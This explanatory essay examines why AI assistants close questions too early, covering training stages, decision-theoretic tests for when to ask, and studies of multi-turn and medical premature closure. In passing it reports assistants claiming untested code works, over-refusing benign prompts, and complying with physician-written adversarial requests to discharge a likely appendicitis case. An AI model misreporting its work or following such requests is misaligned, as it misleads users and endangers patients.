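# Pressure toward closure in open-ended conversations with AI assistants

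## What closure means and how assistants are trained

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which its developer has trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Closure is any move by the assistant that treats a question, a task or the conversation itself as settled or finished. Most closure is welcome. For example, someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol just wants the number. Closure is premature when the available information, or the user's purpose, does not support it. The user's purpose matters most in exploration, where people use conversation to generate, compare or refine possibilities before they choose one. One proposed explanation for premature closure is that developers train assistants on human judgements of their replies. This may be right for some kinds of closure and wrong for others,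 so each kind needs to be considered separately.

### Four acts in one conversation

In an invented example, a biochemist is measuring how fast an enzyme breaks down a dye. Freezing often damages enzymes, but her samples that were frozen overnight work about a fifth faster than the fresh ones did. She describes this to an assistant and says she wants to think through what might be happening before she runs anything else. The assistant replies that freezing and thawing broke up clumps of the enzyme, exposing more of it to the dye. It calls this "the key insight" in her data, adds a closing summary, and wishes her luck with the write-up.

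The clumping explanation could be true. But she has not said whether both sets of samples came from the same batch or whether she used the same dye solution on both days, and she asked for help thinking rather than a verdict.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studies conversations in which details of a task arrive over several turns. Its term "answer attempt", meaning a reply that contains a complete proposed solution, is useful for identifying early answers. The assistant made an answer attempt in its first reply, before it knew about the batches or the dye.

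Sounding certain is a matter of wording, and it can vary while the timing stays fixed. Had the assistant written "if both sets came from one batch, my first guess would be clumping", the answer attempt would have come just as early. It would also have been a provisional answer, one that states its assumptions and stays open to revision. (The reverse happens too. A flat "it was clumping" might be perfectly reasonable an hour later, once she has ruled out the batch and the dye.)

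An assistant declares success when it claims that the conversation has achieved something, for example by calling an idea "the key insight". In practical work the claim can be less dramatic, as when an assistant writes an analysis script and reports that it works without having run it. An assistant can also announce a breakthrough in "how we are framing this" when the cause of an odd result is still unexplained.

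The summary and the good wishes move toward ending the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings*, a founding study of how people end conversations, observed that a conversation "does not simply end, but is brought to a close". *Closing Up Closings* (2002) describes how this worked in their telephone recordings. One speaker offers a remark that could lead toward the end, such as a proverbial summary of the call, and the other accepts or declines it. The biochemist can decline the assistant's summary by asking another question, but she then has to reopen a subject she never agreed to close.

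### Sycophancy, length and refusal

Three other habits of assistants overlap with these acts, and complaints about one easily turn into complaints about another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also online as the RLHF Book, describes sycophancy as over-agreeing with users' stated beliefs or flattering them, even when that makes a response less truthful. "The key insight" sounds flattering, but an assistant can also push toward closure without flattery. If it had told the biochemist that her result was obviously noise and not worth an afternoon, it would still have answered early, sounded certain and encouraged her to stop. An assistant can also be sycophantic without closing anything, for example by warmly agreeing with every new hypothesis she suggests. The two tendencies can move in opposite directions between versions of a model. Anthropic, the developer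 of Claude, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, its term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone.

The length of an answer also doesn't determine whether it closes a question. The three-word answer "It's the clumps" settles the matter. Several paragraphs of hedges, wording that signals doubt, can leave open a simple question that one line would have settled. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, lists among the assistant's faults that it could "give long hedging answers to simple questions".

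Refusal usually leaves the question open as well. Anthropic uses "over-refusal" for refusing to respond to benign prompts. If the assistant had declined to discuss enzymes on safety grounds, the biochemist would have had good reason to complain, but the question of what caused her result would still have been open. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) count refusal among the remedies for premature closure. They define premature closure as a language model committing to an answer or to medical advice when it would have been safer to ask for more information, hold back, send the patient to urgent care or refuse. An assistant that refuses and then ends the conversation does close the conversation, but it still leaves the question open.

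### Where the terms come from

Handler and colleagues took their term from medicine, where it is at least four decades old. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, used it in a study that asked physicians, residents and medical students to write complete problem lists from three case abstracts. A year later Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, audited patients' records and judged that in 24 of 35 cases the diagnostic conclusion was unjustified in a way that fit premature closure. Other physicians had accepted such conclusions without question. Premature closure is now usually defined much as it was in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), as the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal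 medicine* examined 100 diagnostic errors and found that premature closure was the most common single cause. However, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, point out that researchers have typically inferred premature closure rather than measured it.

The medical sense of premature closure only partly applies here. A diagnosis is made for a patient and ideally has a right answer, so closure is premature when the evidence is thin. In the biochemist's conversation, closure would have been premature even if a later experiment had proved the clumping explanation correct, because she wanted to lay out the possibilities before choosing among them.

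The idea of a pull toward closure comes from psychology. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) describe a "need for cognitive closure", a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. The strength of this need differs stably between people and also varies with circumstances. It works through two tendencies: urgency, or "seizing", is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, and permanence, or "freezing", is the inclination to keep it for as long as possible. An assistant can appear to show both when it answers in its first reply and then keeps that answer after the biochemist mentions that the batches differed.

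The distinction is useful here because a model could do either one without the other. The human motive is harder to apply to a model. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, built their measure of it from several aspects, including a preference for order and discomfort with ambiguity. An early answer from a language model is not evidence of discomfort. If replies that settle things scored better in training, the model will produce more of them, whether or not it has any desire for closure. A model could fill in the questionnaire, but its answers would also be products of that training. So "pressure toward closure" is best read as a claim about which replies training makes likely, with the human motive as an analogy. Handler and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their version in terms of behaviour alone.

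### How training turns a text predictor into an assistant

Assistants are trained in stages, and each stage could in principle push a model toward closure for its own reasons. Most commercial developers publish little about their training, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and intermediate versions from every stage for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

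Training begins with text prediction. The model processes a large amount of text (up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in the first phase for Olmo 3) and is adjusted to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which continues text without treating it as a request. According to the RLHF Book, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if writing a quiz. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that one base model, asked to solve the problem of an overworked student called Clara, added a line about partial credit for good ideas. Coding prompts that ended with the mark closing a code block often got an empty reply, probably because the text already looked complete. A model can therefore stop early even before it is trained on raters' preferences.

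Developers next train the model on supervised examples, which are prompts paired with good responses. Still by predicting the next token, the model learns to produce these responses and the special marker that ends a reply. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and stops.

The content of the examples therefore matters a good deal. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. They asked the contractors to infer as best they could what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information needed to tell which answer the user wants. Such requests call for a clarifying question, one whose reply would change the answer. Because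 the contractors were told to guess or skip, the examples probably contained few such questions for the model to imitate.

The third stage gathers preference data, which are records of which of two or more replies a rater preferred. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Brainstorming accounted for 11 percent of the prompts, so even early data included some form of exploration. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply is often just better than the alternatives, not correct, and that in a longer conversation raters normally compare only replies to the final prompt.

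Developers then fit a reward model to these records. This is a language model that outputs a score for a reply instead of more text. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that every reply has some hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, and dividing through by exp(rA) gives:

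P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Let A be the clumping reply that the biochemist received and B a reply asking whether both sets of samples came from one batch. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.0. The gap is 0.5, exp(-0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, so the model predicts that 62 raters in 100 would pick A. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula itself does not favour closure, and if most raters had picked B, B would have the higher score.

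The model is then trained on these scores by reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the InstructGPT set-up, each episode ends after one reply, so nothing the user might have written next can affect the reward. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the supervised model. Without it, the best policy would be to give the top-scoring reply every time, however narrowly raters preferred it. With it, the ideal solution multiplies the supervised model's odds of A against B by exp((rA - rB)/β). If β is 0.25 and the supervised model gave the two replies equally often, the score gap of 0.5 turns even odds into about 7.4 to 1. The trained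 model would then choose A over B about 88 times in 100, although only 62 raters in 100 preferred it.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that DPO trains the model directly on the chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The preferences don't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3 preference pairs. In most of them, either a large model wrote the chosen reply and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, or a GPT model judged the replies.

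The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. The RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning as taking a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models. Tasks with checkable answers usually include everything needed to solve them, and a clarifying question gets no reward if the rule checks only the final answer. If a habit of answering immediately grew during this stage, raters' preferences would be a poor explanation.

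Because the Olmo team released a version of the model from each training stage, other researchers can look for the stage at which a behaviour appears. The study of sycophantic agreement used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in this way. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage and stayed elevated through training on checkable answers, even though models had supplied or judged most of the preference pairs. This result may not apply to closure, but it suggests that a stage-by-stage test of early answers would need to distinguish the effect of preference training from the effect of human preferences.

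## When a conclusion is premature and when it is useful

An early answer is premature only if waiting would have served the user better. For requests with a right answer, this can be checked using the value of information, a concept from decision theory. A question is worth asking if the reply is expected to improve the result enough to justify the time and effort of asking. Exploration needs a different test because it may have no right answer.

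### Requests with a right answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant about flights to Portland, which could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine. Let p be the probability of the likelier reading. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs them h, and a clarifying question costs c in time and bother. Answering straight away is worth p - (1 - p)h on average. Asking first is worth 1 - c, assuming that the user's reply settles the matter. Asking is therefore better when

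(1 - p)(1 + h) > c

The left side is the probability of misreading the request multiplied by the loss from a misreading. That loss is the value of the right answer the user would have received plus the harm from the wrong one.

Suppose c is 0.1, meaning that asking a question subtracts a tenth of the value of a right answer. If the user only wants to know how long the flight takes, a wrong answer does little harm and h is about 0. If the assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, h might be 2. With few clues, the assistant might give Oregon a probability of 0.7. If the user has mentioned driving on to Seattle, that probability might be 0.95.

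| p | h | Value of answering now | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Answer |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Ask |

At p = 0.95, asking becomes the better choice. The chance of a misreading is 5 percent in both cases, but the expected loss rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which is more than the loss from asking. OpenAI (2025) gives an example with a high h in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

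Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a more general version of this test into an agent. The agent estimates a probability for each thing the user might want, simulates the possible replies to each candidate question, and asks the best question only if the expected gain exceeds its cost. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a cost of 0.05 per question, this method scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best tuned alternative. At 0.20 per question, never asking won, with a score of 0 against -0.96. (That's a weak sort of victory. The agent that never asked was almost always wrong, and came out ahead only because it paid for no questions.)

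In practice all these quantities are uncertain. The probability p is the model's own estimate, and Dong and colleagues found such estimates less reliable for medical diagnoses than for guessing animals. The burden of asking, c, depends on how the work is organised. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply, but if several tasks share one person, a question about one uses up attention that another may need. The user's reply may also settle the matter only with probability r, in which case the left side of the test shrinks to r(1 - p)(1 + h). With r = 0.5, the ticket-buying assistant at p = 0.95 would gain only 0.075 from asking, which is less than c = 0.1, so it should go ahead and buy.

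People seem to roughly weigh the risk of guessing wrong against the effort of asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants scenarios such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask a clarifying question on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, and didn't rise further with a third. This fits the trade-off, since a one-in-two chance of being right is already low enough to justify a quick question. Raising the stakes, for example from opening a cabinet to breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points.

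### Exploration and live options

The ask-or-answer test requires a set of things the user might want and a right answer for each. Dong and colleagues gave their agents a fixed set of actions and questions, and left open-ended dialogue for later work. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked people to reproduce a picture they could look at throughout. They caution that real preferences may be uncertain or still evolving.

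The biochemist with the frozen enzyme samples had no preferred explanation in mind for the assistant to discover.

A better criterion for exploration is that a reply should not drop a live option without evidence against it or a choice by the user. An option is live if someone has raised it, or the known facts plainly allow it, and nobody has ruled it out. Calling clumping "the key insight" fails this test because a different batch or a different dye solution could still have explained the result. If she had said that both sets came from one batch, the assistant could have dropped the batch explanation. The assistant can also favour one explanation without ruling out the other, as in "I'd bet on clumping, but fresh dye could look the same."

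Deadlines make it harder to judge whether a conclusion is premature. Suppose a user is brainstorming names for a café, and the sign-maker needs one by five o'clock. At half past four, twenty more names won't help. But the deadline isn't evidence against any of the names, and the user hasn't chosen one, so an assistant that settles on the Copper Kettle and starts drafting the order has closed the question too early. It could instead recommend the Copper Kettle and mention two runners-up, which takes the user a few seconds to read and leaves the decision with them. If the user says "just pick one", they have chosen to delegate the decision, and the assistant should pick a name.

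An early answer can also be part of exploration. A best man who can't say what he wants from a wedding speech may know as soon as he reads a draft that he wants it shorter, with fewer jokes about the groom's driving. Asking him beforehand might not have helped, because he formed the preference by reacting to the draft. By the live-options criterion, this answer attempt is fine if the assistant offers it as one possibility. A draft could still narrow the options without anyone intending it to, since M R and colleagues cite evidence that writers sometimes revise their work to accommodate a machine's suggestions.

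A reply can meet the criterion for not being premature and still be bad. An assistant could give the biochemist ten possible explanations in no particular order, including three that her own data already exclude. This leaves out no explanation, but it doesn't help her. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 participants chose replies in situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Uncertainty about whether the customer wanted a cocktail or a soft drink made participants more likely to list every drink when there were four, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted when there were eight. The assistant could similarly ask the biochemist which explanations she can check today, and start with those.

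Applying the criterion also takes judgement. Two people may disagree about which options are live, and an assistant can keep an option open in name only with a passing "of course, other factors may contribute". M R and colleagues could hide known details and count how many the assistant recovered, but exploration has no known answers to check against. Raters would probably have to list the live options before seeing the reply. Until someone tries that, the criterion is supported only by argument.

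### The case for answering early

Many wrong answers are easy to fix. Suppose the user notices a wrong answer and corrects it with effort k, and the assistant then gets it right. Answering straight away is worth 1 - (1 - p)k, so asking is better only when (1 - p)k > c. With p = 0.7, k = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the left side is 0.06, so the assistant should answer, because correcting three answers in ten is less work than replying to a question every time. In the table, asking was clearly better at the same value of p.

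*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on ambiguous questions with simulated users. Before each move, the agent compares the value of asking a question with the value of answering. It asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers than when its first answer was final, and it needed less input from them even counting the corrections. However, this only works if the user notices the mistake, and someone who gets the flight time to the wrong Portland may not notice until much later.

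Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, go further and call early assumptions a rational strategy. Developers train models to be helpful, they argue, and often penalize evasive replies. A model that lacks information will therefore tend to guess what a typical user would mean and answer provisionally, instead of refusing or asking endless questions. They place the failure in the gap between what users intend and what they type. To make this precise, they split the probability of a response R in a conversation C across the user's possible intents I:

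P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here P(I | C), or intent inference, is the probability of reading intent I from the conversation, and P(R | I), or task execution, is the probability of producing R once the intent is clear. Suppose a model understands only 55 percent of requests but solves 95 percent of those it understands. If a misread request never leads to a right answer, the model succeeds about 52 percent of the time, and perfect execution would add only about three points. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

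To work on inference separately, researchers put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. They used the simulated conversations from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with complete, single-message versions of the same tasks.

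Across coding, database queries, function calls and maths problems, the mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.6 to 73.9, GPT-5.2's from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8 to 81.9. The three models scored about 87, 91 and 95 when given the whole task in one message, so the mediator closed around three-fifths of the gap. (Liu and colleagues report 92.7 for GPT-5.2, but its four task scores average 91.05.) A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5. This is good evidence that how an assistant receives a request greatly affects its performance, even when the model stays the same.

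Liu and colleagues' claim that capability barely matters is weaker, because it relies on a figure they seem to have misread. They reanalyse the original data, report a "remarkably constant" relative degradation of about 60 percent across models, and take this as a sign of a structural limit. Yet in their own introduction they give the degradation in the same study as about 30 percent. In the original results, models' scores in piecemeal conversations averaged 61 percent of their single-message scores, so 60 percent is roughly the share of the score that models kept, and the average loss was 39 percent. The 30 percent figure is closer to a comparison in the original study's introduction, where scores fall from 90 to 65, a loss of 28 percent.

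The losses also varied, from 34 to 50 percent across models and much more on individual tasks. On function calls, Cohere's Command-A kept 73 percent of its score while Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 35 percent. If missing information alone caused the losses, it's hard to see why two models would differ that much on the same set of tasks.

Another argument for early answers is that users get tired. *Mubeen AI* (Aljafari, Alturki and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arabic language model from the Saudi company MASARAT, designed around "practical closure". Its designers argue that other assistants overload users with options and constant hedging, so users struggle to choose and have to piece the answer together through follow-up questions in an "exhausting dialogue".

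In one of Aljafari and colleagues' examples, a user asks for Imam al-Shafi'i's opinion on some matter from his book, the *Muwatta*, which Imam Malik actually wrote. An assistant could truthfully reply that it found no such opinion there, but that would leave the user stuck. Mubeen instead corrects the mistake, gives al-Shafi'i's view from his own book, *al-Umm*, and offers Malik's view for comparison. This decisive answer gives the user more ways to continue than the cautious one. Mubeen can also ask clarifying questions, but only when necessary. Aljafari and colleagues report that users significantly preferred Mubeen's structured answers, but they give no figures, so the evidence for this approach is mostly their examples.

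### Why a rational strategy can still serve users badly

Guessing early may well be rational for the model, depending on what the reward counts. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and raters deduct 0.4 for a clarifying question but never see the later harm from a wrong guess. If a guess has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7), the model loses 0.3 on average by guessing and 0.4 by asking, so guessing scores better. For the user buying the ticket, a question deducts only 0.1, while a wrong guess does 2 in harm and also loses the 1 for a correct answer. A guess therefore loses this user 0.9 on average, so the user is much better off being asked. These ratings are invented, and Liu and colleagues don't measure the penalty on evasive replies either, but the example shows that a strategy can be rational under a reward and still be bad for the user.

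From the user's perspective, models also don't seem to judge well when to guess and when to ask. A model with good judgment would ask more often when its answer is final than when the user can correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked very little in either case, which made their answers substantially less correct. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort.

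There is also a tension in how Liu and colleagues explain the failures. They argue that the missing details are absent from the conversation, but the simulated user reveals everything needed to solve the task by the end, and they later write that the model usually has access to the raw information. Their example rules for the mediator suggest another cause. The first is to collect details provided exclusively by the user and to ignore the AI's responses. Nobody tested that rule separately, but if it helps, the assistant's own early answers probably contributed to the failures. A wrong guess would then also cause trouble later in the conversation, even when the user supplies the right information.

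When information is missing, the assistant can ask for it, but the quality of its questions matters a great deal. M R and colleagues removed between 1 and 15 details from descriptions of photographs and gave the shortened versions to a small model, Qwen3-8B. Without asking any questions, the model recovered 14.8 percent of the missing details. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7 percent, and after training that rewarded it for recovering details, it recovered 78.2 percent with the same number of questions.

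So the complaint that questions waste people's time is fair for many of the untrained model's questions. Those figures come from simulated users, but M R and colleagues also tested both versions with 76 people, who could stop answering at any time. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and got results that matched the pictures more closely.

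## Answering before enough is known

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* is the best-known evidence that early answers go along with bad results. Its simulated conversations, which Liu and colleagues reused, involved tasks that models could already do and varied only the timing of the information.

### Five pieces of a snowball problem

One of the maths problems is about a boy called Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. Two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. The researchers split this problem into five pieces. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions in later turns that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. An assistant that answers just before the last piece will get three hours, which fits everything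 the user has said so far but is wrong.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plays the user. It has all the pieces, reveals at most one per turn, and picks whichever best fits the conversation, so an assistant that asks about melting should hear about melting. Nobody tells the assistant that more pieces are coming. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

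The study covered 15 models and 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about 20 documents. It ran everything ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The rewording explains little of the 39 percent average loss, because models kept 95 percent of their original score when given all the pieces in one list.

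Splitting up a task doesn't always hurt performance. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they had the whole document. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

The researchers ran every conversation ten times, so they could also separate a loss of aptitude from a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the model's 90th-percentile score across repeated runs of the same task, or roughly how well it does when things go well. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. A model that averages 60 out of 100 might solve the same six problems out of ten in every run, which gives an average aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of zero. Or it might solve each of the ten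 problems in six runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100.

The actual results looked more like the unreliable model. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, leaving about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. So the models could often still do the tasks, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went. Even with most of the randomness in both sides' word choice turned off, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, compared with less than 7 when the same models got the whole instruction at once. Apparently, a slightly different early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

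### Does the early answer do the damage?

On average, scores were higher the later in the conversation the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, 40.5, 51.7 and 60.4 in the next three fifths, and 64.4 in the last. All 15 models did better with a first attempt in the last fifth than in the first, although a few, including DeepSeek R1, peaked a little before the end.

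These figures cover only code and maths. In the other four tasks, models mostly answered in their first reply, so there was too little variation to analyse. (For captions and summaries this was part of the set-up, which required an attempt at every turn. For database queries and tool commands, the models did it without being asked.)

The pattern is a correlation, because the study did not set when the models answered. Some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder to get right. For example, if an opening request sounds complete, the assistant has little reason to wait, and the details that follow are harder to predict. The mix of tasks could also matter, but probably not much. Piecemeal maths problems averaged about 60 and code about 51, so even if all the early answers had been code and all the late ones maths, that would account for about 10 points of a 33-point gap.

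The rule for ending conversations is a bigger worry. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is correct, so if the researchers measured timing against the turns that took place, a successful first attempt always fell on the last turn and counted as late, even if it came quickly. Measuring against the number of pieces would avoid this, and their description fits either method. On the other hand, the same rule helps early answerers, because a wrong attempt carries no penalty and the model can try again next turn, yet they still did much worse.

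A better test would control the timing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close, using problems where the model has to ask for each missing fact. The paper defines k as the smallest number of missing facts guaranteed to settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will identify it in every case, so k is 3, although a "yes" to gills would settle it immediately.

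Huang and colleagues score "final sufficiency", which is whether the facts the model collected determine the answer, separately from whether its answer is correct. On their true-or-false logic puzzles with three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash collected enough information in 40.5 percent of conversations but answered correctly in 67.5 percent. It would have scored about 70 percent by answering correctly whenever it had enough information and guessing at random otherwise, so its accuracy alone would make it look far more careful than it was.

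When asked how many more facts they needed, the models answered "none" less than 1 percent of the time. But when two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, even though the standard prompt included a reminder that the information might be insufficient.

In the most direct test, the system rejected any answer a model attempted before asking a set number of questions. Two Qwen models then collected enough information 9.7 and 25.7 percentage points more often, while two OpenAI models showed no significant change. For the Qwen models, this is stronger evidence than the timing correlation because the researchers imposed the delay. The test still doesn't fully isolate the effect of delay, since rejecting an answer also signals that the model should ask more. The test also measured whether models had enough information, which doesn't guarantee a correct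 answer.

The lack of change in the OpenAI models isn't necessarily evidence against the idea, since blocking early answers can only help a model that gives them. GPT-5, for example, already had enough information when it answered in 95.5 percent of the logic puzzles with three missing facts. It more often made the opposite mistake of asking questions after it had enough information, which it did in 81.5 percent of those conversations.

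How often a model stops early also varies by task. On those logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro had enough information when it answered only 38 percent of the time, far behind GPT-5. On one set of gene regulation problems with four missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 90.6 percent to GPT-5's 62.8 percent. This reversal would be hard to explain if training had given each model a general tendency to answer quickly.

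### Medical questions with something missing

Handler and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 for premature closure in medicine, where a confident answer given too soon can harm patients.

Researchers started with 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which comes from US licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which comes from African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option about 70 percent of the time when none was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often (55 percent on MedQA and 53 percent on AfriMed-QA) and Claude Opus 4.7 most often (81 and 82 percent).

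This shows that the models were reluctant to abstain, but that isn't quite the same as answering with too little information. The patient's case is as complete as before, but the question lacks a correct option, which most exam questions have.

The more realistic test used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. On average, models answered prematurely in 30 percent of them. Among questions that lacked important context, the rate ranged across models from 73 to 96 percent for the 181 low-risk ones and from 5 to 36 percent for the 180 that might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but tend to overlook missing information when a case looks harmless.

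That may be true, but the two rates measure different things. On a low-risk question, a model counted as closing prematurely if it answered without seeking clarification. On an urgent question, it did so if it gave advice without directing the patient to suitable care. A model that replies "go to the emergency department now" passes the urgent test even if it hasn't detected that information is missing. The urgent rate therefore shows mainly that models recognise emergencies, and is little evidence of whether they detect gaps in what the patient has told them.

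The basic prompt probably raised the low-risk rate as well, since it asked for a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". Some responses counted as closure may also have been fairly open. In one case, a patient described recurring hand tremors with no clear cause. Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses in detail, gave some interim advice, and recommended follow-up care. It should have asked about the tremors first, but it didn't settle on one diagnosis.

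Handler and colleagues also used 191 adversarial queries written by physicians to push models into unsafe answers. The models complied with an average of 78 percent of them. In one query, a five-year-old has fever, nausea and the classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. The models had plenty of information and followed a bad instruction anyway, so this result is more about compliance than about answering too soon.

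A safety prompt reduced premature closure on all three kinds of test. For multiple-choice questions, it instructed models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. For open-ended questions, it instructed them to recommend immediate care if a situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. The table gives the percentage of cases with premature closure before and after the prompt was added.

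| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. It seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general, rather than better at recognizing when no option was correct. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on intact questions. On HealthBench questions that included enough context, the models asked for clarification or recommended further care about 3.5 percent of the time with either prompt, so the safety prompt didn't make them noticeably overcautious there.

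The models' rankings also differ by test, which a single score for "premature closure" would hide. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to pick an answer when no option was right, but the least likely to go along with an adversarial query.

Scoring the multiple-choice results requires no judgement, but the open-ended results depend on language models as judges. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied them. The main results use the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which also had the best results on HealthBench. The two judges agreed fairly well about premature closure, with a kappa of 0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 strongly favoured its own answers, but both judges could make the same mistakes.

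### Why early answers stick

An early wrong answer matters little if the assistant drops it once the user supplies the missing facts, for example by changing Jay's three hours to five. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* provides some evidence that models often patch the old answer instead. On several tasks, successive attempts grew longer, and the last ones were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers produced when the whole task was given in a single message. Even the correct programs that models eventually wrote were 27 percent longer on average than correct programs written from the full instruction.

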